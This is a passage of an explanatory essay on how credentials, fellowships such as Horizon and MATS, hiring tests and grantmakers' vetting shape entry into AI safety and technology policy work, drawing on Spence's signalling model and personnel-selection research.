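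The most awkward episode in the article involved RAND, an established think tank run by Matheny. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $15.5 million in the spring of 2023 for research on AI and biosecurity. In April, the month of the first grant, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott circulated a proposal for licensing AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND replied that the document was not final and that the grants had no bearing on its recommendations. Even so, a critic of donor influence has more reason to worry about grants to think tanks than about fellows' salaries, because a senior expert at a famous institution can reach far more officials than a junior fellow can.

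### What has happened since 2023

Horizon has kept growing, and a larger share of its critics are now on the right. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, published after August 2025, counts nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which makes it hard to describe Horizon as partisan. The article's complaint is mostly about export controls on advanced chips, which many people in EA support. One fellow had worked in favour of them at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another worked in Senator Jim Banks's office shortly before Banks introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Banks's office did not respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

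A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows disagree with one another about export controls and EA, and some have published essays against strict regulation of AI. But the article also reports that Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, a figure Zwetsloot had not supplied that year. The donation was more than four times the $2.66 million Horizon had spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Horizon has other donors, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, but it was not yet close to the broad base of support that Zwetsloot said it would need.

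Other groups now train people with different views. The Foundation for American Innovation runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship for people already working in Congress and the administration. Samuel Hammond, its chief economist, told Transformer that technical talent was scarce everywhere "but especially on the right". More fellowships with different funders would reduce any one funder's influence, though none can match the largest companies. Meta alone spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, and staff who know little about AI tend to rely on company briefings.

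Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, broadly approves of the fellowships but asks why Congress relies on outsiders for people it could hire itself. Congress once had its own Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports, but abolished it in the 1990s. Zwetsloot agrees with Kosar on this point and has said he hopes fellowships like Horizon's will one day be unnecessary.

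### Nuclear weapons and pandemics

People who want to work on nuclear risk have less need for a special scheme. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Arms Control Association, the two examples Locke_USA gave Aird, already have teams on nuclear nonproliferation, so an intern there can work on the subject without a funder having to ask for it. Their staff also face less pressure to prove that the topic is relevant, because governments already deal with the treaties and weapons they study. Horizon is a weaker fit because it concentrates on AI and biotechnology. In late 2023, its only fellow outside those fields worked on space.

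Biosecurity is one of Horizon's main subjects. One of its first fellows worked in a new federal office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff, and helped run the programme that sent free Covid tests and masks to people's homes. Others have gone to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress. Horizon has also held a weekend event in Washington with Brown University's Pandemic Center for students and professionals considering the field. A biologist could attend one like it before committing to a biodefence degree.

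### Getting into government in 2026

New graduates have fewer direct ways into the federal government than they did two years ago. The Presidential Management Fellowship has ended, and Horizon's junior fellows can't take placements in federal agencies or Congress. For many new graduates, the practical first step is an internship or research assistant job at a think tank, or an ordinary internship in a congressional office. Think tanks mostly advertise these posts on their own websites, so applicants have to check each site.

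Experienced people have more options. In 2026 Horizon announced an AI Rapid Response Fellowship in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* The fellowship aims to place technical and policy experts in federal offices as quickly as possible. Applications closed on 22 July, according to Opportunity Desk, and the fellows will work full-time on security problems created by the latest AI models. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, offers more permanent work. Its science and technology team has grown from 49 people in 2019 to more than 100.

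Congress has also begun to hire AI staff, on a very small scale. In October 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, advertised for an AI fellow on his personal staff. Irwin (2026), reporting for Transformer, found no other House member who had directly recruited someone to work only on AI. In other offices, the person who handles AI also covers several other subjects. Someone who knows AI well should therefore apply for general legislative jobs too, and expect to spend part of the week on other subjects.

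Horizon says that foreign graduates can apply if they are eligible to work in the United States, and that a think tank is usually their most realistic host. Optional Practical Training (OPT) would cover many of them for now. But if the government goes ahead with its proposed $70,000 fee, permission to work could cost far more than the $39,000 a junior fellow earns in a first term.

### Outside the United States

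Locke_USA warned Aird that nobody seemed to have checked whether funded placements would work in other countries. Think tanks are a much larger part of policy research in the United States than elsewhere, so there are more places to send people. A US law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, also lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people working in government, and a funder abroad would need similar permission.

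Placements in Parliament are also less necessary where civil servants develop more of the policy, as they do in Britain. Britain's technology department brings in people from industry on year-long secondments, and the AI Security Institute can pay above the usual civil service limits to attract technical staff. Both put experts inside government at public expense, which avoids the dispute over donors. But both are aimed at experienced people, so they do little for new graduates.

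British think tanks take interns, and some are close to a political party. The careers service at King's College London tells students who may want to enter party politics to consider how a think tank's views fit with their party's, or to have a good explanation ready. For foreigners who intern in Washington, contacts in Congress and knowledge of its committees are worth much less in London or Brussels. Unless they hope to settle in the United States or work on its relations with Europe, they would usually do better to start in the country whose policy they want to change.

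## Credentials as evidence in hiring

Employers have to choose people before seeing how well they do the job. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer commits to a salary first and may need months to find out what the new person's work is worth. Bad hires also take up managers' time. Ryan Kidd, who helps to run the MATS fellowship, said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast in early 2026 that once an AI safety organisation is growing fast, the main constraint is whether a candidate is good enough to be worth the extra management (*Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*).

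The surest way to find out whether applicants can do a job is to watch them work, but nobody could do that for the 665 people who applied for Rethink Priorities' internship. Employers therefore start with a proxy, something easy to observe that stands in for the quality they care about, such as a degree, a past job at Google or a letter from a well-known researcher.

### Spence's signalling model

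Spence divided the traits an employer can see in applicants into signals, such as education, which applicants can change, and indices, such as age, race and sex, which they can't. The employer begins with a belief about how productive people with each signal are, and offers wages to match. Applicants use those wages to decide whether the signal is worth getting. The employer then sees how productive its new staff are and revises the belief. The process settles when applicants' choices keep confirming what the employer already believes.

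His main example has two kinds of worker. The less able are worth 1 to the employer and the more able are worth 2. The cost of *y* units of education, counting time and effort as well as money, is *y* for the less able and *y*/2 for the more able. The education teaches nothing useful, but the employer still pays 2 to anyone who has reached a level *y\** and 1 to everyone else.

Each person gets either no education or exactly *y\**, because any other amount adds cost without raising the wage. The less able choose no education if 1 > 2 − *y\**, which means *y\** must be above 1. The more able choose *y\** if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, which means *y\** must be below 2. If *y\** is between 1 and 2, only the more able get the education, and the employer is right to think that educated people are worth 2. For example, if *y\** is 1.5, education would leave a less able person with 0.5 after its cost and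 a more able person with 1.25, so only the more able person does better than the wage of 1 available without it.

A requirement of 1.1 would separate the two groups just as well as one of 1.9, which costs able people more and gives the employer no extra information. Signaling can even leave everyone worse off, including the able. If half the workers are able and nobody can signal, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. If the employer requires a signal of 1.5, the able end up with 1.25 and the rest with 1. Autor (2016), in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, concludes that a free market can produce too much information, because the information may be worth less than it costs.

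In Spence's example, though, a worker produces the same amount whatever the employer knows, so sorting people adds nothing to total output. But a research organisation with ten places will do much better work if it gives them to the right ten people, so a credential that only sorts applicants can still be valuable.

In the signaling model, a credential is evidence of ability only if able people can earn it more easily than others. A machine-learning PhD with good publications is probably good evidence, since strong researchers have less trouble getting papers accepted. A master's degree that admits most people who can pay is poor evidence, because the fee doesn't depend on ability and is hardest on people without money. AI tools may also have weakened some signals by making it easy for anyone to produce a polished essay or a working program.

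### Signalling and skill

The other main account of education, which economists call human capital, is that people earn more after a course because it made them better at the work. Both accounts can explain why employers prefer graduates, but they differ on what would happen if departments gave PhDs to many more people. If the degree builds skill, the extra graduates would become better researchers, whereas if it is only a signal, employers would gradually learn that a PhD meant less and would ask for something else as well.

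An employer can mostly ignore whether a PhD improved a candidate's skills or only signalled skills they already had, but the difference matters to someone deciding whether to do one. A quicker credential could provide the signal, while five years of real training are harder to replace. The difference also matters to the field, because only the training produces better researchers.

In AI safety, there is evidence both that a PhD teaches research skills and that employers treat it as a sign of other qualities. Gleave observed that people with doctoral training more often use baselines and repeat their experiments, which suggests that the PhD teaches something. But Aird noted that employers value an unfinished PhD much less than a finished one. A student who leaves six months before the end has learned nearly as much as one who stays, so an employer who marks the first down heavily is using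 the title as a sign of something else, such as persistence. Most credentials probably do both, and nobody has measured how much of a safety researcher's PhD is training.

### What a screen saves and loses

As a made-up example, suppose that 1,000 people apply to an AI safety organisation and 50 of them could do the job well. Of those 50, 60 per cent have a relevant graduate degree, as do 20 per cent of the other 950. The employer gives its work test, a scored sample of the job's real tasks, only to applicants with such a degree.

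That leaves 220 people, of whom 30 are suitable, so the suitable share rises from 5 per cent to 13.6 per cent. The degree is three times as common among suitable people as among the others, so it triples the odds that a candidate is suitable, from 1:19 to 3:19. If each test takes two hours to mark, marking time falls from 2,000 hours to 440, or from about a year of one person's work to 11 weeks.

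The employer has also excluded 20 of the 50 suitable applicants. Most of the remaining applicants are still unsuitable, so the degree is useful for deciding who takes the test but would be a very poor basis for deciding who gets the job.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many people the employer needs. With three posts to fill, 30 suitable candidates are plenty, unless the best person was among the 20 rejected. An employer that would hire every suitable person loses two-fifths of them. To get them back, it would have to mark another 780 tests, which would take 78 hours for each suitable candidate recovered. The field loses more if every organisation uses the same proxy, because they all reject the same 20 people.

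Screening by credential becomes much less useful if the credential is common. If half of the unsuitable applicants had the degree, the employer would still lose 20 good candidates and would have to test 505 people. Only 5.9 per cent of those tested would be suitable, barely more than the 5 per cent among all applicants.

A short exercise may work better than a degree for screening applicants. Suppose every applicant does an exercise that takes 15 minutes to mark, and 80 per cent of suitable people and 20 per cent of the rest pass. The employer spends 250 hours marking the exercise and then 460 hours on full tests for the 230 who pass. That is 270 hours more than screening by degree, but the employer finds 40 suitable people instead of 30. This result depends on whether such a short exercise can be that accurate.

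An employer that screens by degree also can't learn from its mistakes, since it never sees how the people it rejected would have done. Spence described a similar problem in a footnote, in which employers get no evidence that could correct their beliefs about people who never appear in a market, so discrimination can persist. The employer in the example could test one in ten of the 780 people it screened out, which would take 156 hours and find about two suitable people in a typical round. One round would show little, but after several the employer would have a fair idea of how many suitable people its screen was rejecting.

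### How well each method predicts performance

Psychologists measure a selection method by its predictive validity, the correlation between people's scores and how well they later do the job. A validity of 0 means the scores are useless, and 1 means they predict performance perfectly. For more than two decades, many people relied on the figures in a summary by Schmidt and Hunter (1998). Then Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) that many of these figures were much too high because researchers had corrected them wrongly.

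The correction deals with a real problem called range restriction. Suppose a company tests 100 applicants and hires the ten with the highest scores. Those ten have nearly the same score, so their scores can't explain much of the difference in their work, and the correlation among them looks low even if the test did very well at separating them from the other 90. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards, using the ratio of the spread of scores among all applicants to the spread among those hired. If a company hires the top half on the test alone, the spread falls from 1 to 0.6, and the correction raises the correlation by 67 per cent.

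Only studies that test applicants and then follow those hired can measure the spread of scores in both groups. In about 80 per cent of the studies, researchers instead tested existing employees who had been hired by some other method. Hiring narrows the spread in those studies only to the extent that the new test correlates with the original method. Sackett and colleagues calculated that even if the correlation were 0.5, the employees' spread would normally be at least 90 per cent of the applicants'. Earlier researchers had often applied the large correction from the first kind of study to both kinds.

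The estimated correlation between ability-test scores and job performance depends partly on which statistical corrections researchers apply. Schmidt and Hunter started from an average correlation of 0.28. Correcting for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction raised it by another 42 per cent, to 0.51. Sackett and colleagues kept the first correction, dropped the second and pooled more studies, which gave 0.31. A 2023 follow-up by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, listed an updated estimate of 0.23.

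| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Validity exceeded in about 90% of settings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| Years of education | 0.10 | no new estimate | – |

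In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same planned questions and is scored in the same way. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a candidate in the top half on a structured interview has about a 64 per cent chance of being in the top half at the job. The chance is about 61 per cent for a work test and 52 per cent for years of experience, which is barely better than a coin toss. An employer can do better by combining methods. Sackett and colleagues averaged over every combination of five common methods and found a revised validity of 0.47, only slightly below the 0.51 from the old figures.

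Other researchers objected that most studies of existing employees do need a correction for range restriction. The disagreement matters little to an employer. When Sackett and colleagues applied the largest correction they considered plausible for such studies, their estimates rose by 0.02 on average and 0.04 at most. Structured interviews still ranked first, but their predictive accuracy varies a lot between settings, and a work test is slightly more accurate in the worst case.

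The figure for education is the least reliable in the table. Sackett and colleagues couldn't re-estimate it because the original source gave too little information. It is also based on years of schooling across all sorts of jobs, with a year in a famous laboratory counted the same as a year in a bad one, so it provides very little evidence about whether a machine-learning PhD predicts good research. The low figure for experience has the same weakness, since it measures how long people worked, while an employer who asks for a track record wants to know what they achieved.

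The figures support testing people on the work itself, since the four best methods were all specific to the job. (The table leaves out the fourth, a questionnaire about a person's past, scored by which answers have predicted good performance.) But work tests and job knowledge tests are less useful for choosing beginners to train than for hiring people who already have the skills, and Sackett and colleagues couldn't tell whether structured interviews work equally well for beginners. Their ranking also doesn't cover references, publications or fellowships, which AI safety employers rely on heavily.

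### The 2019 proposal to do without credentials

The forum post *Identifying Talent without Credentialing In EA* (2019) asked whether EA employers could find good people without relying on universities. It pointed out that an employer who hires only people Google would hire has to compete with Google for all of them. Someone from a less famous university with good open-source work may be nearly as able and much easier to recruit. Credentials also miss some qualities that EA employers want. For example, a PhD doesn't show that someone studying existential risks would keep dangerous information secret if publishing it would help their career.

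The author suggested three approaches:

- **Hire more people on trial.** In some kinds of research, a bad project does little harm and an excellent one may start a new field. An employer could therefore hire many untested people and expect most not to work out. The author warned that Rocket Internet, which started large numbers of companies and shut the failures, had got a horrible reputation from repeated layoffs.
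- **Train people for other employers.** A company hesitates to spend two years training someone who may then leave for a competitor. A donor to one animal charity has less reason to mind if its trained staff go to another.
- **Subsidise apprentices.** Donors could pay for people who aren't yet useful enough to justify a salary, in the hope that they will be later.

Fellowships such as MATS now follow much of the second and third suggestions. MATS doesn't employ its fellows, who get grants from a third party, and it expects them to go on to other organisations.

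In the comments, Peter, an employer who hired EA researchers, said that a reliable work test and interview let him hire fairly confidently without paying much attention to credentials. A sceptic asked why he should succeed where ordinary companies had not. The sceptic said that many companies also use work tests but would still be far more likely to hire someone with ten successful years of work than an equally skilled graduate.

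Another commenter gave several possible reasons, and Peter agreed with them. Managers may choose people with credentials because such choices are easier to defend if things go wrong, and companies may be bad at hiring. An ordinary company can often find someone with ten years in a similar job, while an EA research organisation usually can't. Some research tasks are also unusually easy to test. A sample cost-effectiveness model is good evidence of how well someone will build others, but no short exercise is equally good evidence of how well someone will perform as a chief executive. The sceptic accepted that the objection had assumed an efficient job market.

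This exchange is fairly consistent with the research on selection, which supports using work tests but puts their validity at only 0.33. Peter's confidence was more reasonable for hiring someone to do narrow research tasks than it would be for hiring someone to lead a research agenda over several years.

One reader questioned the premise because EA organisations already seemed to care more about work experience than degrees, and were unusually willing to consider people without traditional qualifications. The author replied that "credentials" was meant to include experience. By that definition, which Aird also uses, the reader had described employers who preferred one credential to another. Asking for experience instead of a degree doesn't help a graduate who can't get a first job.

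### What AI safety employers ask for

More recent surveys mostly support that reader. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) summarises answers from 38 people running leading organisations that work on making advanced AI go well. Several said that, outside technical research, a fellowship or a course from the training organisation BlueDot could teach people enough about AI to get hired if they were talented or had spent one to three years building relevant skills. For policy jobs, one to three years of general policy experience was plenty. Respondents strongly advised people to publish essays, projects and software to show employers what they could do.

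They struggled most to find good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and Europeans who also understood AI. Outside institutions can supply nearly all of this. Someone who has run an office or worked in a ministry may need only a short course on AI to become a strong candidate, and would gain little from another degree.

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that hiring managers wanted experienced recruits who could take charge of work without much supervision. They would accept a strong record in another field because so few people had five years in AI safety. The article's example of a research lead was a recognised expert with publications and collaborators. Employers also wanted candidates to explain in their own words why AI risk mattered, partly because most of the organisations were small and couldn't match the salaries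 of large technology companies.

BlueDot says AI safety organisations see its free 30-hour course as a strong signal of motivation. It has an obvious interest in saying so, though the leaders 80,000 Hours surveyed also recommended its courses more than any other programme. Thirty hours on AI risk are presumably less tedious for someone who cares about it, so the course only just meets Spence's condition. Kidd believed applications to BlueDot were growing by about 370 per cent a year. If most applicants for a job have taken the course, it will hardly help any of them, and applicants who haven't taken it may start to look odd.

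The evidence on technical research is older and more detailed. In early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 researchers, leaders, funders and other experts for MATS. Most organisations wanted people who could run many experiments quickly and learn from each one. The safety teams at the largest AI companies also set a very high standard for programming, because a weak developer could easily get lost in their code. The report suggested comparing such candidates by how many papers or pieces of code they had produced in the same time, allowing for quality, and how fast they had finished a coding test. Quality is harder to judge than quantity or speed, however, and an employer who only counts papers will favour people who publish many thin ones.

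Nobody had an equally easy way to recognise people with original ideas about what to study. A few interviewees thought that general intelligence or coding tests would do. Most thought it took long conversations with several experts, usually over weeks. This is a serious problem for anyone hiring a research lead, because a lead's main job is to generate and choose ideas. A doctoral adviser has had years of such conversations with a student, so an employer may learn more from a good adviser's frank letter than from the degree.

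According to Kidd, some companies had begun by 2026 to let candidates use AI in coding interviews, because they would use it all the time on the job. He expected the ability to manage people and AI systems to matter more as AI took over more programming. A coding score from 2024 is therefore weaker evidence today, though checking whether an AI's output is correct still takes skill.

A weakness of all four accounts is that none compares what employers said they wanted with the people they went on to hire. An employer may sincerely say that degrees don't matter and still find that most of its favourite applications come from people with good degrees.

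### Fellowships, references and public work as credentials

MATS has the best figures on whether AI safety ignores credentials. Kidd said that about 20 per cent of its fellows had no bachelor's degree, many of them because they were still students, and about 15 per cent already had a PhD. So neither degree is necessary for one of the field's most competitive programmes, and a 20-year-old who has done impressive research can get in before graduating.

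But getting in without some research to show is very hard. Kidd advised having a finished piece of work, technical skill and a strong reference from someone people in the field trust. He also said that fellows with research experience did much better on average, and he thought many people would be wise to stay at university and finish a PhD. The field has partly replaced degrees with other credentials, but a university is still one of the best places to earn those other credentials.

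Policy employers rely more on formal qualifications, especially for senior posts at think tanks. When an advertisement asks for a PhD "or equivalent experience", applicants without a PhD are at a disadvantage because they have to persuade a busy reader that several years of different work are equivalent.

Fellowships have become credentials too. According to Kidd, MATS gives participants credibility through a reference from a senior researcher, a published piece of work, and having passed its selection process. It accepted about 7 per cent of people who completed the latest full application. Kidd said that 80 per cent of its 446 alumni had gone on to permanent work in AI safety, counting some independent researchers with grants.

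Much of this success probably comes from selection. yams and colleagues wrote that the main research phase lasted only ten weeks, while the necessary skills usually took years to develop, so MATS found it more reliable to pick people who were "90 percent of the way there". An employer who prefers MATS alumni is largely relying on MATS's judgement of applicants, just as an employer who hires from Cambridge relies on the university's. This can work well, since MATS spends far more time on selection than a small organisation could. But if MATS overlooks someone, every employer that follows its judgement will overlook them too.

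For some mentors, MATS tests applicants on something close to the work itself. Applicants to work with Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, spend ten hours on a small research project, in which they may use AI, and present what they find. Kidd preferred tests of this kind, but they are hard to run for every mentor, so MATS also reads CVs and uses standard coding tests. He admitted that these proxies were less specific than he would like, but thought they were no worse than what other employers used.

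He also recommended that people who weren't ready for MATS try other programmes first, including ARENA, which he said could strengthen an application. This is sensible advice for each applicant, but if everyone follows it, applicants may need one fellowship to get into another, and then a good paper from the second to get a job. Kidd warned that attending MATS often wasn't enough without strong work to show for it. The extra steps are useful if each one teaches something. If they only help people stand out, they are like a higher *y\** in Spence's model, which requires able people to get more education without giving employers any better information.

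Among new credentials, a replicated paper or a useful tool has two advantages over the name of a fellowship on a CV. An employer can inspect the paper or tool directly, and it has value even if it never gets its maker a job. The fellowship's name is least useful to an employer who doesn't know how the programme chose people.

### Who each proxy shuts out

Requiring a PhD shuts out people who left university for work and can't live on a student's income for five years. It also delays able people who learned to do research elsewhere. Requiring a master's degree is hardest on people without savings and on foreigners, who face extra fees and limits on their right to work. Asking for experience instead helps some of these people but shuts out new graduates.

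References depend on whom a person has been able to meet. An excellent letter from a supervisor who is unknown outside one country may mean little to an employer in Berkeley. 80,000 Hours advises people to attend events and get to know people in the field, particularly in Washington. This is good advice for applicants, but it means employers will more easily find people who live nearby, can afford to travel and enjoy that kind of socialising.

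Judging candidates by their public work favours people with free evenings and good written English, although in principle anyone can produce it. It can also exclude some of the most relevant experts, because people in government, companies and biosecurity often can't publish what they do. An official who has spent ten years on classified programmes may be able to offer only a job title and references from former colleagues.

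Fellowships often require people to move to Berkeley or London for several months, which is difficult for parents, carers and anyone who would have to give up a secure job. Employers need people who care about AI safety, but if they judge this by whether applicants have read the usual essays and use the usual terms, they will reject some who care just as much and would have brought a different view.

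Work tests also favour some candidates over others. A student on holiday can find ten unpaid hours more easily than someone with a full-time job and two children. American research has also found average differences between Black and white candidates on most selection methods. In figures collected by Sackett and colleagues, white candidates score higher on average by 0.79 standard deviations on ability tests, 0.67 on work tests and 0.23 in structured interviews. A gap of 0.79 puts the average Black candidate at about the 21st percentile of white candidates, and a gap of 0.23 at about the 41st. Some of these estimates are approximate because they come from mixed groups of applicants and employees, and the gaps may differ in other countries or among AI researchers.

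Structured interviews now appear to predict job performance better than ability tests do, with a much smaller gap in scores between groups, so an employer who can afford to interview people may not have to choose between fairness and accuracy. Psychologists used to think that giving ability tests less weight would make hiring fairer but much less accurate. *Insights from an updated personnel selection meta-analytic matrix*, by Berry, Lievens and colleagues, revisits that trade-off because new estimates make ability tests look far less accurate than before.

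An employer can also let applicants qualify in more than one way. In the earlier example, it could give the full work test to everyone with the degree and the short exercise to the other 780 applicants. If the exercise worked equally well for people without the degree, 388 people would take the full test, including 46 of the 50 who were suitable. Marking both the exercises and the tests would take 971 hours, less than half the time needed to give everyone the full test, and the employer would lose four suitable applicants instead of twenty.

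## Credentials as evidence in grantmaking

A training or research grant pays someone for several months to carry out their own plan. An employer hiring the same person has already defined the job, and can use a trial period, correct mistakes and change the work if a project fails. A funder usually pays in advance and may hear little until the money has run out. According to the forum post *What's wrong with grantmaking*, applicants also have to work out what the field needs, design a project to meet that need and propose themselves to run it, so the grantmaker must judge all three at once.

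Grantmakers often have to assess applicants in fields they don't know. A company that hires interpretability researchers already employs people who can mark applicants' work tests. A small fund may get applications on interpretability, export law and vaccine manufacture in the same month, and would need a different test and marker for each. It is therefore likely to rely more on what applicants have already done and on who will vouch for them.

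### From application to decision

Suppose a physicist who has just finished a PhD asks for six months' living costs to study machine learning and try some interpretability projects. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* lists an almost identical case as something it would support. In *Our grantmaking process*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, whose team earlier made grants through the Long-Term Future Fund, explains in more detail how it decides.

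One of the fund's managers takes charge of the application, writes an assessment of its benefits, drawbacks and cost, and scores the application from −5 to +5. Other managers then read both and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, which it says is between 2.5 and 3. If three managers gave the physicist 4, 3 and 1, her average would be 2.67, which would pass a threshold of 2.5 but not one of 3. Other reviewers then check matters such as compliance with charity law, and nearly every application that gets this far passes.

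The other managers read the assessment before they score, so their scores aren't independent. If the first manager knows little about interpretability and is impressed by the physicist's university, the others may well be impressed by it too. The fund could reduce this risk by having one manager score each application without seeing the assessment.

At Coefficient Giving, the physicist would send a proposal and a personal statement of no more than 250 words each, a short budget, a two-page CV, her academic transcripts and answers to a few other questions. Staff may consult outside advisers or hold a brief video interview, and they aim to decide within six weeks. She would have only 500 words to explain her research plan and career, so her CV and transcripts are probably a large part of the evidence.

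### The 2019 dispute about vetting

In *EA is vetting-constrained*, Toon Alfrink (2019) asked why EA had billions of dollars and many capable people looking for work, but so few new organisations to employ them. He knew at least five founders who wanted money to hire such people, and guessed that there were 10 to 20 organisations like theirs. Funders might think these organisations were too weak, or might lack the staff to evaluate them and so hold back or fund an established organisation instead. Alfrink suspected a combination of the two. He first posted anonymously because he didn't want to endanger projects he was involved in by criticising their potential funders.

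Alfrink's evidence was mostly anecdotal. One funder interviewed a startup and then rejected it. When the founders pressed for feedback, the funder said it lacked the expertise to evaluate projects on existential risk, and so "we rely more on the strength and quality of references". Another startup approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which had told the startup that it didn't have the capacity to review the application properly. The fourth funder postponed its decision from November to December and then until after the holidays, and had still not replied when Alfrink wrote. Possibly none of the funders had evaluated the proposal.

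The funder that relied on references did so because it couldn't judge the project itself. It did not claim that references were good evidence about that kind of project. A funder can come to decide a grant based on the applicant's degree for the same reason.

A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy replied that Alfrink was roughly right but that vetting wasn't quite the problem. Funders had already made some of the easy grants, and the rest took more work. The case for a grant might be confusing, the applicants might be unknown, or the team might need advice or persuading to work on something more useful. The grantmaker wanted more people who could both judge and mentor new projects. The grantmaker also thought lowering the standard would probably be bad for the world, but couldn't easily say why.

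The manager of the EA Meta Fund, which supported projects to build up EA itself, disagreed more directly. In its first open round, the fund received far fewer applications than expected and had time to vet more. It funded about a quarter of them. The manager was reasonably confident that about half fell below the standard and thought the remaining quarter were borderline. Further investigation usually confirmed the manager's first impression. A year later, the fund was still getting only about 12 applications a round. Nobody else gave acceptance figures. These figures are evidence against Alfrink's explanation, but only for one kind of project, and the manager said that other fields were different.

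Another commenter thought the scarcest resource was the time of senior experts with good judgement. In their view, extra grantmakers would help less than Alfrink hoped, because they would have to consult the same few busy experts about anything ambitious. Someone replied that venture capitalists are seldom leading experts in what they fund, and judge a company partly by the strength of its founders. But venture capitalists can learn which founders to trust from which companies eventually make money, while funders of existential-risk research may never get such clear feedback.

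The usefulness of an outside credential depends partly on what the funder lacks. A funder that mainly lacks mentors should value a good PhD because its holder needs less advice, while one that lacks expert judgement can rely partly on that of the thesis examiners. If good applications are scarce, as at the Meta Fund, the funder has time to consider more than the CV.

### What funders look for

Only one factor on the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's list is directly about an applicant's achievements. The fund prefers people with a record of valuable work, especially related work, but will consider newcomers to AI safety who show other signs of promise. It also looks at how the project would reduce risk and whether the applicant could use more money well. It will accept a high chance of failure if success would be very valuable.

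The fund also considers what it would learn from a grant. Its team was the first to pay for Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, when other funders doubted the value of anything but papers and dense blog posts. The team thought the videos might be useful in themselves, and wanted to find out whether that kind of work could succeed. The fund also tries to avoid supporting people who might commit academic fraud, and projects that could do harm by speeding up AI or making dangerous AI look safe. A degree is poor evidence on most of these points.

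The fund publishes no weights for the factors, and its managers give each application one overall score. Applicants therefore can't tell how much a track record counts, and the managers may not know either. The fund could score each factor separately, as interviewers do in structured interviews, though this might work less well for grants than for jobs.

Linchuan Zhang, a part-time manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, described its decisions in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022), posted under the name Linch. He would not have been surprised if the fund immediately rejected more than half of its applications because they had no plausible way to improve the long-term future. When managers seriously considered a project but rejected it, it was usually because they doubted that the applicant was right for it. They might doubt the person's general ability or only their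 suitability for that project, and he admitted that poor vetting was sometimes to blame. Applicants often wrongly concluded that the fund wasn't interested in their subject or country.

If that was typical, credentials matter more than the list of factors suggests, because they are evidence about the person. But they help only if they address the grantmaker's particular doubt. A good mark in a machine-learning course would help a physicist if the grantmaker doubted their programming, but would do little if the concern was whether they could work alone for six months.

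Linch also argued that grantmakers shouldn't spend long on most applications, because the good ones will get money, the bad ones won't, and most of those in between would make little difference. He thought an hour spent finding or advising an excellent project was usually worth more. For the same reason, he regretfully gave little feedback. This is probably a sensible use of a grantmaker's time, but it puts unusual applicants at a disadvantage, because a reader with ten minutes can take in a degree from a well-known university much faster than an unfamiliar career. Michael Plant worried in reply that if nearly every grantmaker was too busy to give feedback, applicants would never improve their projects.

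### Rejections that other funders can't see

An applicant rejected by one fund can apply to another, which may not know about the rejection. Even if it does know, it often can't find out why. The first funder may have discovered serious misconduct, disliked the budget or not had time to read the application. It may be unable to repeat what a referee said in confidence, and spreading an unproved rumour could do the applicant great harm.

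As a made-up example, suppose 200 projects apply to the first funder and 60 of them are good enough to fund. It has time to evaluate only half, chosen at random, and those include 30 of the good ones. It approves 80 per cent of the good projects it evaluates and 10 per cent of the others, which makes 31 grants. The 169 unsuccessful projects then go to a second funder. Of the 100 that nobody has evaluated, 30 per cent are good, compared with about 9 per cent of the 69 that the first funder rejected. If the second funder can't tell which group a project is in, it can only assume a 21 per cent chance that the project is good.

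Applicants who are still looking for money are worse on average than those who first applied, which economists call adverse selection. A second funder would learn a lot from knowing whether anyone had evaluated a rejected project, even without the reasons for the rejection. If another funder did evaluate it, a strong CV should count for less than it would for a new applicant, because that funder saw the same CV and still said no.

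Funders can also make the opposite mistake and defer too much. One commenter on *EA is vetting-constrained* compared this to allowing only one venture capital fund in Silicon Valley. Another commenter, who helped run a group of individual EA donors, had spent about five months trying to get another EA funder to discuss sharing its applications. He had heard the objection that a funder wouldn't want others to pay for projects it thought bad, but he replied that the most successful venture capital firms regularly reject companies that later become worth billions, so EA funders were unlikely to be right about every rejection.

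Approvals can also mislead donors. Open Philanthropy believed that individual donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated organisations, according to a passage quoted in the same discussion. Suppose one funder supports the physicist because of her university, a second supports her because the first did, and an employer is then impressed by both grants. All three favourable judgements would rest on her degree alone.

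### Degrees compared with personal contacts

An outside credential is most useful when the funder has never heard of the applicant and can't assess the work. A fund manager who doesn't understand virology can give some weight to an applicant's virology PhD and good publications, because experts have examined them. But these credentials are weak evidence that the proposed question is new, or that answering it would make a pandemic less likely. The manager would learn more about both from an hour's conversation with another virologist.

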